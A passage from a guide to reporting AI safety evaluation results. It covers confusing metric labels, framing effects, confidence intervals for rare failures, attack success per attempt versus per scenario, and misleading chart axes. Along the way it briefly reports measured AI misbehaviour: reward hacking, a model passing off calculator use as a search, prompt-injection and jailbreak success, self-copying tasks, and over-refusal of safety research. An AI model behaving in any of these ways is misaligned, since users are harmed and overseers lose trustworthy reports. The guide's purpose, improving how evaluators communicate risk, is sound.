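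On 8 April, the day after publication, Anthropic listed several corrections to the card, including fixes to two misspelt model names and a quotation from the wrong model. None concerned these captions. *Claude Mythos Preview* mentions further corrections on 14 April but does not describe them.

One news article on the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, first treated its scores of 89.5% and 91.8% on the missing-tool and missing-material tests as achievements. It then called them hallucination rates of around 90% and described these as similar to OpenAI's rates of 5.8% to 10.9%. The comparison makes sense only if Opus 4.7 hallucinated in 10.5% and 8.2% of cases. The writer may have copied a wrong label or made a mistake. The Decoder, an AI news site, got the direction right, reporting that Opus 4.7 had the lowest hallucination rate of the tested models when users requested a missing tool.

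In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic used "honesty rate" and "non-hallucination rate" as the captions for the same kinds of test. It defined the honesty rate as the share of false premises that the model rejects both when asked directly and when asked indirectly. Under this definition, a reader can't correct the April figure by subtracting it from 100, because the remainder would include mistakes as well as dishonesty. A model that accepts a made-up theory both times is mistaken, but it isn't dishonest in Anthropic's sense, because it doesn't contradict itself. If Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the premises both times, its dishonesty rate was at most 20% and could have been much lower.

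### Counting safe answers or unsafe ones

OpenAI's main measure of whether a model produces forbidden content is called "not_unsafe". In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it is the share of test responses that did not break the company's policies. The table has the note "higher is better", so readers don't have to untangle the double negative to know whether a high number is good. Calling the measure "safe" would claim too much, because a grader who finds no violation has not shown that a response is safe in every respect. But "share of responses that broke no policy" would be just as cautious and much easier to read.

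A high score can also make a failure look small. On prompts about extremism, GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, which means that 7.5% of its responses broke the policy. The previous model scored 1.000, with no violations. OpenAI noted that most of the declines in the table were not statistically significant.

The same card includes an estimate for which lower is better. OpenAI replayed conversations representative of ordinary use and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break its harassment policy. In the earlier table, where higher is better, the model's score for harassment is 0.822. To compare the two, a reader has to convert 0.822 into a failure rate of 17.8% and remember that this rate comes from prompts that OpenAI chose because its models handled them badly.

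OpenAI still used not_unsafe for GPT-5.6. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, that card reports a "defender success rate", where higher is better. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, a perfect score is 1.000. In August, OpenAI added results from an automated attacker under the same heading, but these measure how often attacks succeed, so a perfect score is zero.

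Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on 78 models, mostly counts failures. Its chemical weapons benchmark measures the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt. For reward hacking, it reports the share of runs in which the model cheated to complete a task. Gray Swan marks both "lower is better". In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a break rate of 1.4% on the chemical benchmark, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 5.7%. If the tracker instead reported the share of attempts that the safeguards withstood, the scores would be 98.6% and 94.3%, and few readers would guess that Gemini's safeguards had failed about four times as often.

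Gray Swan's labels can mislead too. The benchmark is called "Chemical Misuse Safeguards", and the tracker's list of the newest models puts "5.7%" directly after this name without repeating whether high or low numbers are better. A reader who starts with that list could easily take 5.7% as a very low score for safeguards.

Reporting the share of safe answers rather than unsafe ones can make a change look much smaller. Suppose that Tern's predecessor gave safe answers to 99.0% of 10,000 test prompts and Tern gives safe answers to 98.0%. Safe answers have fallen by about 1%, from 9,900 to 9,800, but unsafe answers have doubled, from 100 to 200. A report that shows only the safe share presents this as a drop of one percentage point. Whether such a change is statistically clear depends mainly on the number of prompts.

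The effect is strongest near 100%. A fall from 50% to 49% safe answers increases failures by only 2%, from 50 to 51 in every hundred. Drafters can therefore use either measure for common failures without hiding much, but for rare harms they should show the failures, because failures can hurt someone and the safe share hardly changes.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example to follow. The company predicted that disallowed sexual content would increase by 40% compared with GPT-5.5, and gave the underlying rates of 0.05% and 0.07% in the same sentence. The 40% alone would probably have alarmed readers more than it should, since the increase amounts to 2 extra turns in 10,000. The shares of turns without such content are 99.95% and 99.93%, which look almost identical.

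Reporting the failure rate instead of the success rate also makes grading mistakes look larger. GPT-5.5's score on hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868, so its apparent failure rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text; its policies allow such translations. Testers should check the individual cases before anyone reports that failures have doubled.

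### How the wording changes a choice

A decision-maker who knows whether a high number is good or bad may still react differently to "98% safe" and "2% unsafe". Psychologists call this a framing effect, and much of the evidence for it comes from medicine.

In a 1982 experiment, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked 238 patients, 424 radiologists and 491 graduate students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains that surgery gave the better five-year outlook but had a slightly higher immediate risk. Some participants read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through radiation and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same facts stated as deaths, such as 10 patients dying from surgery and none from radiation. Only 18% of those who read about survival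 chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The frame also affected the radiologists, despite their expertise.

Framing also affects how people judge a product when no gamble is involved. In 1988, Levin and Gaeth described the same minced beef to some consumers as 75% lean and to others as 25% fat. Those who were told it was 75% lean rated it as less greasy and of higher quality. The difference shrank when consumers tasted the meat. Reading a safety score is more like this experiment than the cancer one, since the reader forms an impression of one model from one percentage. The effect of tasting also suggests that executives who have never used the model may be more open to framing than testers who have worked with it for weeks.

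*Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review of communication methods, describes a study with a similar result. When participants relied on the figures in the scenario instead of their own experience, a positive frame made them more likely to choose surgery.

In the best-known framing experiment, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One saves 200 of them for sure, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, more than 70% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but more than 70% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* calls the effect widespread and robust.

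Other evidence is weaker. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* notes that some earlier studies of survival and mortality wording found no significant effect, and others found only a small one. The size of the effect may depend on the task. In the cancer experiment, people weighed an immediate danger against a later benefit, so a small change in how frightening the danger seemed could change their choice. A release decision often involves a similar trade-off. But decision-makers also discuss it for days and may see the same result in several forms, so the effect on them could well be smaller than on people filling in a questionnaire.

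Giving both frames is an obvious remedy, and the evidence partly supports it. In the experiment in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. The cancer communication review describes a randomised study with a similar pattern, in which participants given the negative frame found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than those given the positive or mixed frame.

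Presenting both frames together therefore had much the same effect as presenting the positive frame alone, rather than an effect halfway between the two. For a safety report, this means that adding "98% safe" to "2% unsafe" could make the finding more reassuring, even though it adds no information. Drafters should still give both figures when a result is close to the value that would change the decision, because a reader who sees only one can't easily notice how it influences them. But when the harm is rare and serious, the failure figure should come first and in larger type.

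### Labels and axes

A good label makes clear which event the testers counted and whether a high number is good or bad. "Hallucination rate" does neither reliably, because it can refer to wrong facts, invented tool results or both, and people can easily put it on the wrong bars. The table shows rewritten versions of some of the labels above.

| Label and value | Clearer version |
|---|---|
| Dishonesty rate: 80.0% | False premises that the model rejected both times (higher is better): 80.0% |
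| not_unsafe, harassment: 0.822 | Responses to difficult harassment prompts that broke the policy (lower is better): 17.8% |
| Chemical Misuse Safeguards: 5.7% | Chance that one attempt gets past the chemical weapons safeguards (lower is better): 5.7% |
| Refusals on AI safety research: 18% | Legitimate research requests that the model refused fully or partly (lower is better): 18% |
| Self-preference: 0.4 | Extra points out of 10 that the model gave to work it believed was Claude's (0 is best): 0.4 |

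The longer versions take up more room, which is a problem in a chart with twenty bars. If high numbers are good for every bar, or bad for every bar, the drafter can say so once, on the axis. A note in the caption is less reliable because people often copy a chart into a slide without its caption.

The evidence on misleading charts suggests that it is a bad idea to turn the axis upside down so that good results always appear at the top. A chart of attack success would then have 0% at the top and 100% at the bottom, and a rising line would mean that the model had become safer.

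*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey et al., 2015) tested four common distortions, including an inverted axis, and distinguished charts that exaggerate or understate a message from charts that reverse it. An inverted axis reverses the message because readers expect higher values further up, so they mistake a rise for a fall. Reversal is the more serious error for a release decision because it can lead someone to approve the more dangerous of two models. Someone who only overestimates the difference between the models still knows which did better.

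An honest designer can cause the same mistake. The Mythos Preview captions made Anthropic's own model look worse. *Avoiding Deception* quotes a definition from Pandey and colleagues that counts a chart as deceptive if it may create a belief that differs from the actual message, "with or without an intent to deceive". The chapter adds that Andy Kirk, another writer on data visualisation, objects to using the word "deception" when nobody meant to mislead. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone reading a system card.

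If a designer wants good results at the top, plotting the opposite event on an ordinary axis is safer than flipping the axis. The chart would show the share of attacks that failed, rising from 0% to 100%, instead of attack success with 100% at the bottom and 0% at the top. For rare harms, this brings back the problem of invisible changes near 100%, so it is usually better to plot the rate of harm and write "lower is better" beside the axis.

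### Averages that move the wrong way

Mixed polarities do the most damage when someone combines them into a single score. Suppose that Tern gives safe responses to 98% of ordinary prompts and that 12% of attacks on it succeed. A colleague preparing a one-line summary averages the two percentages and gets 55:

(98 + 12) / 2 = 55

Later tests show that attackers have improved and that 20% of attacks now succeed. The safe response rate has not changed. The new average is 59:

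(98 + 20) / 2 = 59

The model has become easier to attack, but its safety score has risen 4 points to 59. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell that anything was wrong, because 59 is a plausible score.

The colleague can correct the direction by turning attack success into attack resistance before averaging. Resistance falls from 88% to 80%, and the average falls from 93 to 89:

(98 + 88) / 2 = 93

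(98 + 80) / 2 = 89

Subtracting from 100 works for an attack success rate because every attack either succeeds or fails. It doesn't help with a refusal rate over a mix of harmful and harmless requests, because both 0% and 100% are bad. Drafters have to split that rate by type of request before using it in any average. Subtracting from 100 also doesn't help with a measure in hours or a measure of favouritism that can be positive or negative.

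Even when a high number means the same thing on every measure, an average can hide a weak safeguard. A score of 89 could come from 98% and 80%, or from 89% on both measures, and the two cases need different repairs. An attacker will also target the weakest point, whatever the average is. If a decision page has room for two numbers, printing both scores is better than printing their average. Averages make more sense when all the parts measure how often the same event happens, as in Gray Swan's reward-hacking score, which is the mean cheating rate across 25 scenarios.

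Sometimes, though, testers need to combine two measures into one number, because a model can easily do well on either by failing the other. OpenAI tests whether a model avoids overwriting a user's files, but a model that does nothing would pass every time. So for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also measured how often the model completed a difficult task without overwriting the wrong data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but matched it on the combined measure.

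OpenAI scores monitors that read a model's reasoning with g-mean², which multiplies the share of problem cases the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything catches 100% of the problem cases but leaves 0% of the harmless ones unflagged, so its g-mean² is zero. Averaging the two shares would give 50%, which would make a useless monitor look partly effective.

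## Reporting rates, rare failures and uncertainty

Tern gave unsafe answers to 200 of 10,000 prompts, twice as many as its predecessor's 100. If the safety team had run only 1,000 prompts on each model and counted 20 failures for Tern and 10 for its predecessor, a chart of the results would look the same, with bars at 2% and 1%. But the smaller test would be much weaker evidence that Tern is worse, because a few extra failures by chance could account for most of the gap.

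### Ten failures against twenty

A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with a result, given how few cases the testers ran. Testers usually report a 95% interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. To compare two models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts with the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. For Tern and its predecessor it is about half a percentage point:

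√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0054

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, here in percentage points:

1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.54 = −0.1 to 2.1

Tern's true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 points lower than its predecessor's to 2.1 points higher. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The best single estimate is still that failures have doubled, and nearly all of the interval is above zero, but many readers would wrongly take "not statistically significant" to mean that there was no regression. With 10,000 prompts per model and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.7 to 1.3 points and the regression would be clear.

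A test of this size would often miss a real increase in failures. If Tern's true failure rate were 2% and its predecessor's 1%, a comparison with 1,000 prompts each would show a statistically significant difference only about 45% of the time. By Miller's sample-size formula, the team would need roughly 2,300 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the two models' failures are unrelated.

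The verdict also depends on the significance threshold the testers choose. For its forecasts of forbidden content from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test and counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. For 10 failures against 20, that probability is about 9.7%, so the result would be significant under OpenAI's rule but not under the more common 5% rule. A looser rule catches more real regressions but also flags more false ones. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once, so if it checked 20 categories in which nothing had changed, it could expect up to two to look significant.

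The GPT-5.5 card gave readers less information. OpenAI called most of the declines statistically insignificant but did not list the exceptions or print the number of prompts beside the scores. The fall on extremism from 1.000 to 0.925 could easily be chance if each model was given 40 prompts (3 failures against none), but not if each was given 400 (30 against none).

Medical researchers use a stricter procedure to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. They decide in advance how much worse the new treatment may be, and claim success only if the whole interval stays within that limit. If Tern's team had set a limit of 0.5 percentage points on the increase in failures, the small test would not support release, because the interval reaches 2.1. The decision page could then read: "Failures rose from 10 to 20 in 1,000. The true increase could be as high as 2.1 percentage points,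 and our limit is 0.5."

Drafters should print the interval for the difference, because readers are bad at working it out from two separate intervals. If Tern had failed 22 times instead of 20, its interval would be 1.3% to 3.1%, which overlaps with its predecessor's 0.4% to 1.6%. But the difference would still be statistically significant, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.3 points. When Belia and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in leading journals to position two averages so that the difference was just statistically significant, many wrongly placed the 95% intervals end to end, which takes considerably stronger evidence than significance requires.

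### What zero failures can rule out

A system that passes every test may still have a true failure rate above zero, but the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which makes the result look more conclusive than it is. It is better to estimate how high the true rate could be before zero failures would be surprising. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

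If Tern passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, estimated by dividing three by the number of tests. At two million sessions a day, that rate would mean 6,000 failures a day, provided that the tests resembled real use. The estimate is rough when there are very few tests, but the exact calculation still works. It shows that Tern's 0 successes in 12 self-copying tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22% on tasks of that kind.

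In tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when its strongest safeguards were on. The attacker had 10 attempts at each scenario, or 1,290 in all. If every attempt counts as an independent test, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.23% of attempts. If only the scenarios are independent, it is 2.3% of scenarios. The 2.3% limit is more cautious, since ten attacks on the same web page have a lot in common. Anthropic printed "0%" and "0/129" side by side. A reader who knows the rule needs "0/129" to work out the limit, because "0%" doesn't show how many scenarios were tested.

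Some failures are too rare for any practical test to detect reliably. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays past conversations with a new model. OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and warns that a run of a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%. If users had two million conversations a day, they would encounter the failure about once every five days.

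*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to estimate the risk of failures that have not yet happened. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone sends the same request a thousand times. The researchers therefore measured each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, took the ten highest values in a small test, and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can help evaluators decide what to investigate further, but reports should show decision-makers the factor of ten beside each forecast. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use.

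### When the test prompts are not ordinary prompts

That assumption often fails because testers pick difficult prompts on purpose. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that the error rates on its main test of forbidden content, which uses such prompts, "are not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying such a rate by the number of daily sessions would not give a sensible estimate of harms. OpenAI separately forecast that, in ordinary use, about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

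A hard test set usually overstates how often ordinary users will see a failure. A set of known attacks can understate how often a determined attacker will cause one, because the attacker will invent new attacks. The estimate of 6,000 failures a day in the example could therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on the test, so the report needs a sentence on how the testers chose the prompts.

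OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases to check how well each kind of test predicts what happens after release. For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts predicted it correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is a serious weakness because developers compare results on these prompts from one model to the next.

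The replay method was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

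A confidence interval would not have revealed that miss, because it accounts only for chance variation in which conversations the testers sampled. A larger sample would have produced a narrower interval around the same wrong number. The report needs to state separately any doubts about whether the test resembles real use or whether the grader is right. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) calls this kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty and finds that there is no standard way to report it. One practical option is to include the method's past errors, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.6 card. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, a model already in use, the simulated rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2.

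### Per attempt, per target or per person

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

The statements "1% of attacks succeed" and "a persistent attacker will probably get in" can therefore describe the same safeguard. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded when an attacker had 100 attempts at each test environment. The company added that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk", but a reader who looked only at the chart would see a very short bar and could miss that risk.

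Real attempts are rarely independent, so drafters should measure the success rate over many attempts if they can, rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The likely reason for the gap is that some targets are easy and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one.

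The card for Claude Opus 5 gives both kinds of figure. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without probes, which are an extra safeguard that inspects material before the model acts on it. These are the results for two models with extended thinking:

| Model and safeguard | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no probes | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
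| Claude Opus 5, with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5, no probes | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Without probes, Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts but gave way in about a third of the scenarios. For Mythos 5, the probes seemed to help slightly when Anthropic counted attempts and to hurt when it counted scenarios. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a drafter who printed only one column could have reported either that the probes helped or that they hurt. Anthropic also bolded the best score in each column and noted that the bolding did not account for the margin of error, but few readers will remember that note when they look at the scores.

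The threat determines which figure belongs on the decision page. The rate per attempt is closer to the risk if a customer's agent may come across a hostile web page once, while the rate per scenario matters more if an attacker can keep trying against one target. Anthropic points out that its test deliberately gives the attacker an advantage, since real attackers seldom know the exact set-up and could be detected each time they try. Drafters can account for this by stating how many attempts the company's monitoring would plausibly allow and giving the success rate for that number.

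The success rate also depends on whether a report counts attempts or people. For its November 2026 contest, Gray Swan lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179, or about 26%, broke a model at least once. These participants averaged more than 130 breaks each, so the rate per attempt mostly reflects how active a skilled minority was.

The choice of denominator also affects the reported rate of ordinary mistakes. OpenAI found that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The new model made more claims in each response, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Someone who relies on whole answers, such as a patient reading medical advice, gets the smaller improvement.

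### Test items that fail together

All the intervals so far assume that each test item is a separate piece of evidence. Evaluations often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating one question into many languages. If Tern fails one of ten rewordings of a prompt, it will probably fail some of the others, so the ten results contain less information than results from ten unrelated prompts would.

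Miller applied a standard remedy from the social sciences to AI evaluation. Testers group related items into clusters and calculate a standard error that allows for correlation between items in the same cluster. They can't work out the size of the correction from the number of questions alone. On a reading test called DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). It was 1.9 times as large on a maths test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, and 10% larger on a third test.

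Counting related tests as independent can understate the upper limit on a rare failure rate. Suppose Tern's 1,000 clean tests were really 100 scenarios with ten rewordings each, and Tern handles all ten rewordings of a scenario the same way. The team then has only 100 independent results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% instead of 0.3%, which means up to 60,000 failures a day instead of 6,000.

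Running the same prompts again reduces uncertainty only up to a point, because it averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of which prompts the testers chose. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but no amount of repetition would get it below about 6.6. Comparing two models question by question on the same set takes less testing to detect a given difference, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions and the shared difficulty cancels out.

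Reporting practice has only partly caught up. The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues requires a measure of uncertainty with its confidence level, and gives full credit only if the developer also states the number of runs. ISED also asks evaluators to share statistical information on uncertainty. But when *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reviewed studies of AI hiring tools, 21 of the 28 sets of results had no measure of variability. Developers' cards fall in between. Anthropic described one factual score for Claude Mythos 5.1 as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars". This is better than not mentioning uncertainty, but that summary doesn't show how wide the bars are. The company did better in the card for Opus 5, when a safeguard appeared to raise an attack rate from 0.39% to 0.43%. It explained that the difference was one extra success in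 2,800 attempts and indistinguishable from noise.

### Percentages or counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested whether students reason better with percentages or with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single imagined group. In one of the 15 problems, students had to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. In percentages, 1% of women have the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. In natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women have the disease and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 healthy women. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. Across all 15 problems, students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

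A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) confirmed the advantage of natural frequencies but found much lower success rates, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Because most people get the answer wrong even with the better format, drafters should do any such calculation that a decision depends on, such as how many of a monitor's alarms will be real, and print the answer.

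Natural frequencies help mainly by sparing readers the work of combining several rates, so they may not help with a single rate. In a study by Woloshin and Schwartz (2011), nearly 3,000 American adults understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better when these were given as percentages than as natural frequencies. Counts are also hard to compare when their denominators differ. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

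Percentages work well for rates above about 1%. Below that, "8.6 in 100,000" is probably easier to understand than "0.0086%", as long as the report uses the same denominator for all rare failures. If the tests resemble real use, the report can also give the expected number of failures per day.

### Drawing the uncertainty without losing the reader

Charts usually show intervals as error bars, which readers often misread. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, found that people looking at a bar chart judged values inside the bar to be more likely than values the same distance above its top. On a chart of failure rates, this would lead readers to expect the true rate to be lower than the bar shows, which is more dangerous than expecting it to be higher. A dot with a line through it avoids the problem because it has no filled bar.

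*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* argues that showing the whole distribution of results is more informative than an interval. For the Opus 5 coding test, a chart with one dot for each of the 40 scenarios would show 27 dots at zero and 13 above it, which a reader can't see from an average of 0.56%. Dots can also represent probability. Kay and colleagues (2016) found that people estimated bus arrival times more consistently from 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance, than from a smooth curve. But a board member may see such a display only twice a year, while bus passengers use one every day, so a labelled range in words and numbers is the safer default for the decision page.

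Drafters sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear it will confuse executives or make the company look unsure of its own tests. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made them see the figure as less certain, as it should, but only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. A vague statement that the true number might be higher or lower reduced trust more. A range such as "between 1.1% and 2.9%" is therefore better than "results may vary" for both trust and accuracy.

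Reporting uncertainty can protect trust when a forecast turns out wrong. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people use overnight temperature forecasts to decide whether to treat roads with salt. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a single temperature. They also trusted the forecasts more and lost less trust when forecasts were wrong. Participants made many decisions and soon learned the outcome of each. Executives approve a few models a year and may never learn whether a reassuring number was right, so they have much less chance to learn that the reported ranges are reliable.

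Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) found that people tended to interpret a bare range in line with their existing views, and did so less when they could see which values were more likely. An executive eager to release Tern could read "−0.1 to 2.1" and settle on the lower end. Printing the best estimate of 1.0 beside the range makes that harder, as does having the executive agree to a limit before the test.

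## Choosing axes and scales for charts

Tern failed on 20 of 1,000 prompts (2%), up from 10 (1%) for its predecessor. A designer can make that increase look trivial or alarming without changing either number. On an axis from 0% to 100%, both bars are barely visible. On an axis from 0.9% to 2.1%, Tern's bar is eleven times as tall as its predecessor's. On an axis from 0% to 3%, it is twice as tall, which matches the data. The designer also chooses a linear or logarithmic scale, which other models to include, and whether to draw the threshold.

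### Where the axis starts

Truncating an axis means starting it above zero. In a bar chart, the bars' lengths are then no longer proportional to their values. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart in which one tax rate was 1.13 times as high as another but had a bar six times as tall. Starting an axis at zero can also mislead. The paper reproduces a *National Review* chart that made global warming nearly invisible by starting the temperature axis at 0°F.

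Specialists disagree about whether line charts should start at zero. Alberto Cairo, a writer on data visualisation, recommends a zero baseline when height or length represents the value, but not necessarily for lines. Chad Skelton thinks most line charts should start at zero unless zero is arbitrary or starting there would hide an important change.

Some AI evaluations use scales on which zero is arbitrary. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Claude Opus 4.8 has an Elo rating of 1,890 and GPT-5.5 has 1,769. Only the gap between Elo ratings is meaningful, and Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* converts this gap into a 66.7% win rate for Opus 4.8. Bars starting at zero would differ in height by only 7%, so plotting the win rate would be clearer.

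In Correll and colleagues' first experiment, 40 people recruited online saw simple charts with axes starting at 0%, 25% or 50%. They rated how different the values were, or how fast they were changing, on a five-point scale. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the ratings by 0.36 points on average, and starting it at 50% raised them further. The effect was about as large for line charts as for bar charts.

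In a second experiment, with 32 people, marking the truncation with a visible break or a fade near the bottom of the bars did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. In a third, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. Truncation did not make their estimates of the change less accurate, but they still rated the change as more severe when the axis started higher. These experiments were small and used charts without any real subject, but they suggest that readers can get the numbers right and still come away with an exaggerated impression.

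Training doesn't seem to help much either. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that truncated axes misled 83.5% of participants across five studies. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about truncated axes, and people who were better at reading graphs were no less affected. PhD students in quantitative fields were only slightly more resistant than those in the humanities, and only when nobody had warned them. A board therefore can't rely on its most numerate member to correct for a truncated chart.

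A designer can also exaggerate a change without altering the baseline by making the chart taller and narrower, so that the same line looks steeper. This change of aspect ratio had the largest exaggerating effect of the distortions tested in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*. Truncated bars came next, followed by bubbles whose area represents a quantity, according to a course assignment by Si.

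In a randomised experiment on a representative sample of Americans (*Misleading graphs in context*), the story around a line graph affected people's judgements more than its axis did. Truncating the axis distorted their estimates of percentages, but mainly among people who were poor at reading graphs. System cards surround their charts with text, so this experiment may resemble a release decision more closely than one that shows charts alone. If so, the wording beside a chart deserves at least as much care as its axis.

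### Differences and ratios

The harm from truncation also depends on what the reader wants to know. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, analysed answers from 122 people who saw bar charts of monthly profits in two years. People who had to say which of two months had the larger difference in profit did equally well with and without truncation. Those who had to say which month had the larger percentage change were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly if the truncated bars reversed the true order.

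Such a reversal can happen with correct data. Suppose that success on a network-intrusion test rises from 60% for Tern's predecessor to 75% for Tern, and success on a web-hacking test rises from 50% to 60%. The first score has grown by a quarter and the second by a fifth. If the axis starts at 40%, the visible bars grow from 20 to 35 units on the first test and from 10 to 20 on the second. Web hacking now seems to have doubled, while network intrusion seems to have grown by only 75%. To find where the order flips, the designer can set the two visible growth rates equal, with t as the start of the axis:

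15 / (60 − t) = 10 / (50 − t)

The answer is t = 30, so any axis starting below 30% keeps the true order. Long and Kay advise against a fixed truncated axis when the designer doesn't know what question readers will want to answer, which is usually the case for a public system card.

Drafters are probably most tempted to truncate the axis when all the scores are close to 100%. Tern resisted 88% of attacks in one round of tests and 80% in the next. On an axis that starts at zero, the second bar is only about a tenth shorter than the first, so the drop is easy to miss. On an axis that starts at 75%, the second bar is less than half as tall as the first, which exaggerates the drop. Plotting the percentage of attacks that succeeded, 12% and then 20%, on an axis from 0% to 25% makes the change easy to see and keeps the bars in proportion.

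### The GPT-5 launch charts

A truncated axis still gives the largest number the tallest bar, but some of the charts in OpenAI's August 2025 livestream introducing GPT-5 did not. FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, pointed out that a bar labelled 69.1% was the same height as one labelled 30.8% and shorter than one labelled 52.8%. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) identifies 52.8% as GPT-5's score on a coding test and 69.1% as the score of an earlier model, o3. The mistake favoured GPT-5, because o3's bar should have been about 30% taller than GPT-5's.

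In another chart from the livestream, on deception, the bar labelled 50.0 was shorter than the one labelled 47.4. Viewers could not tell from the chart whether the bar's height or its label was wrong, so they could not tell which result was worse.

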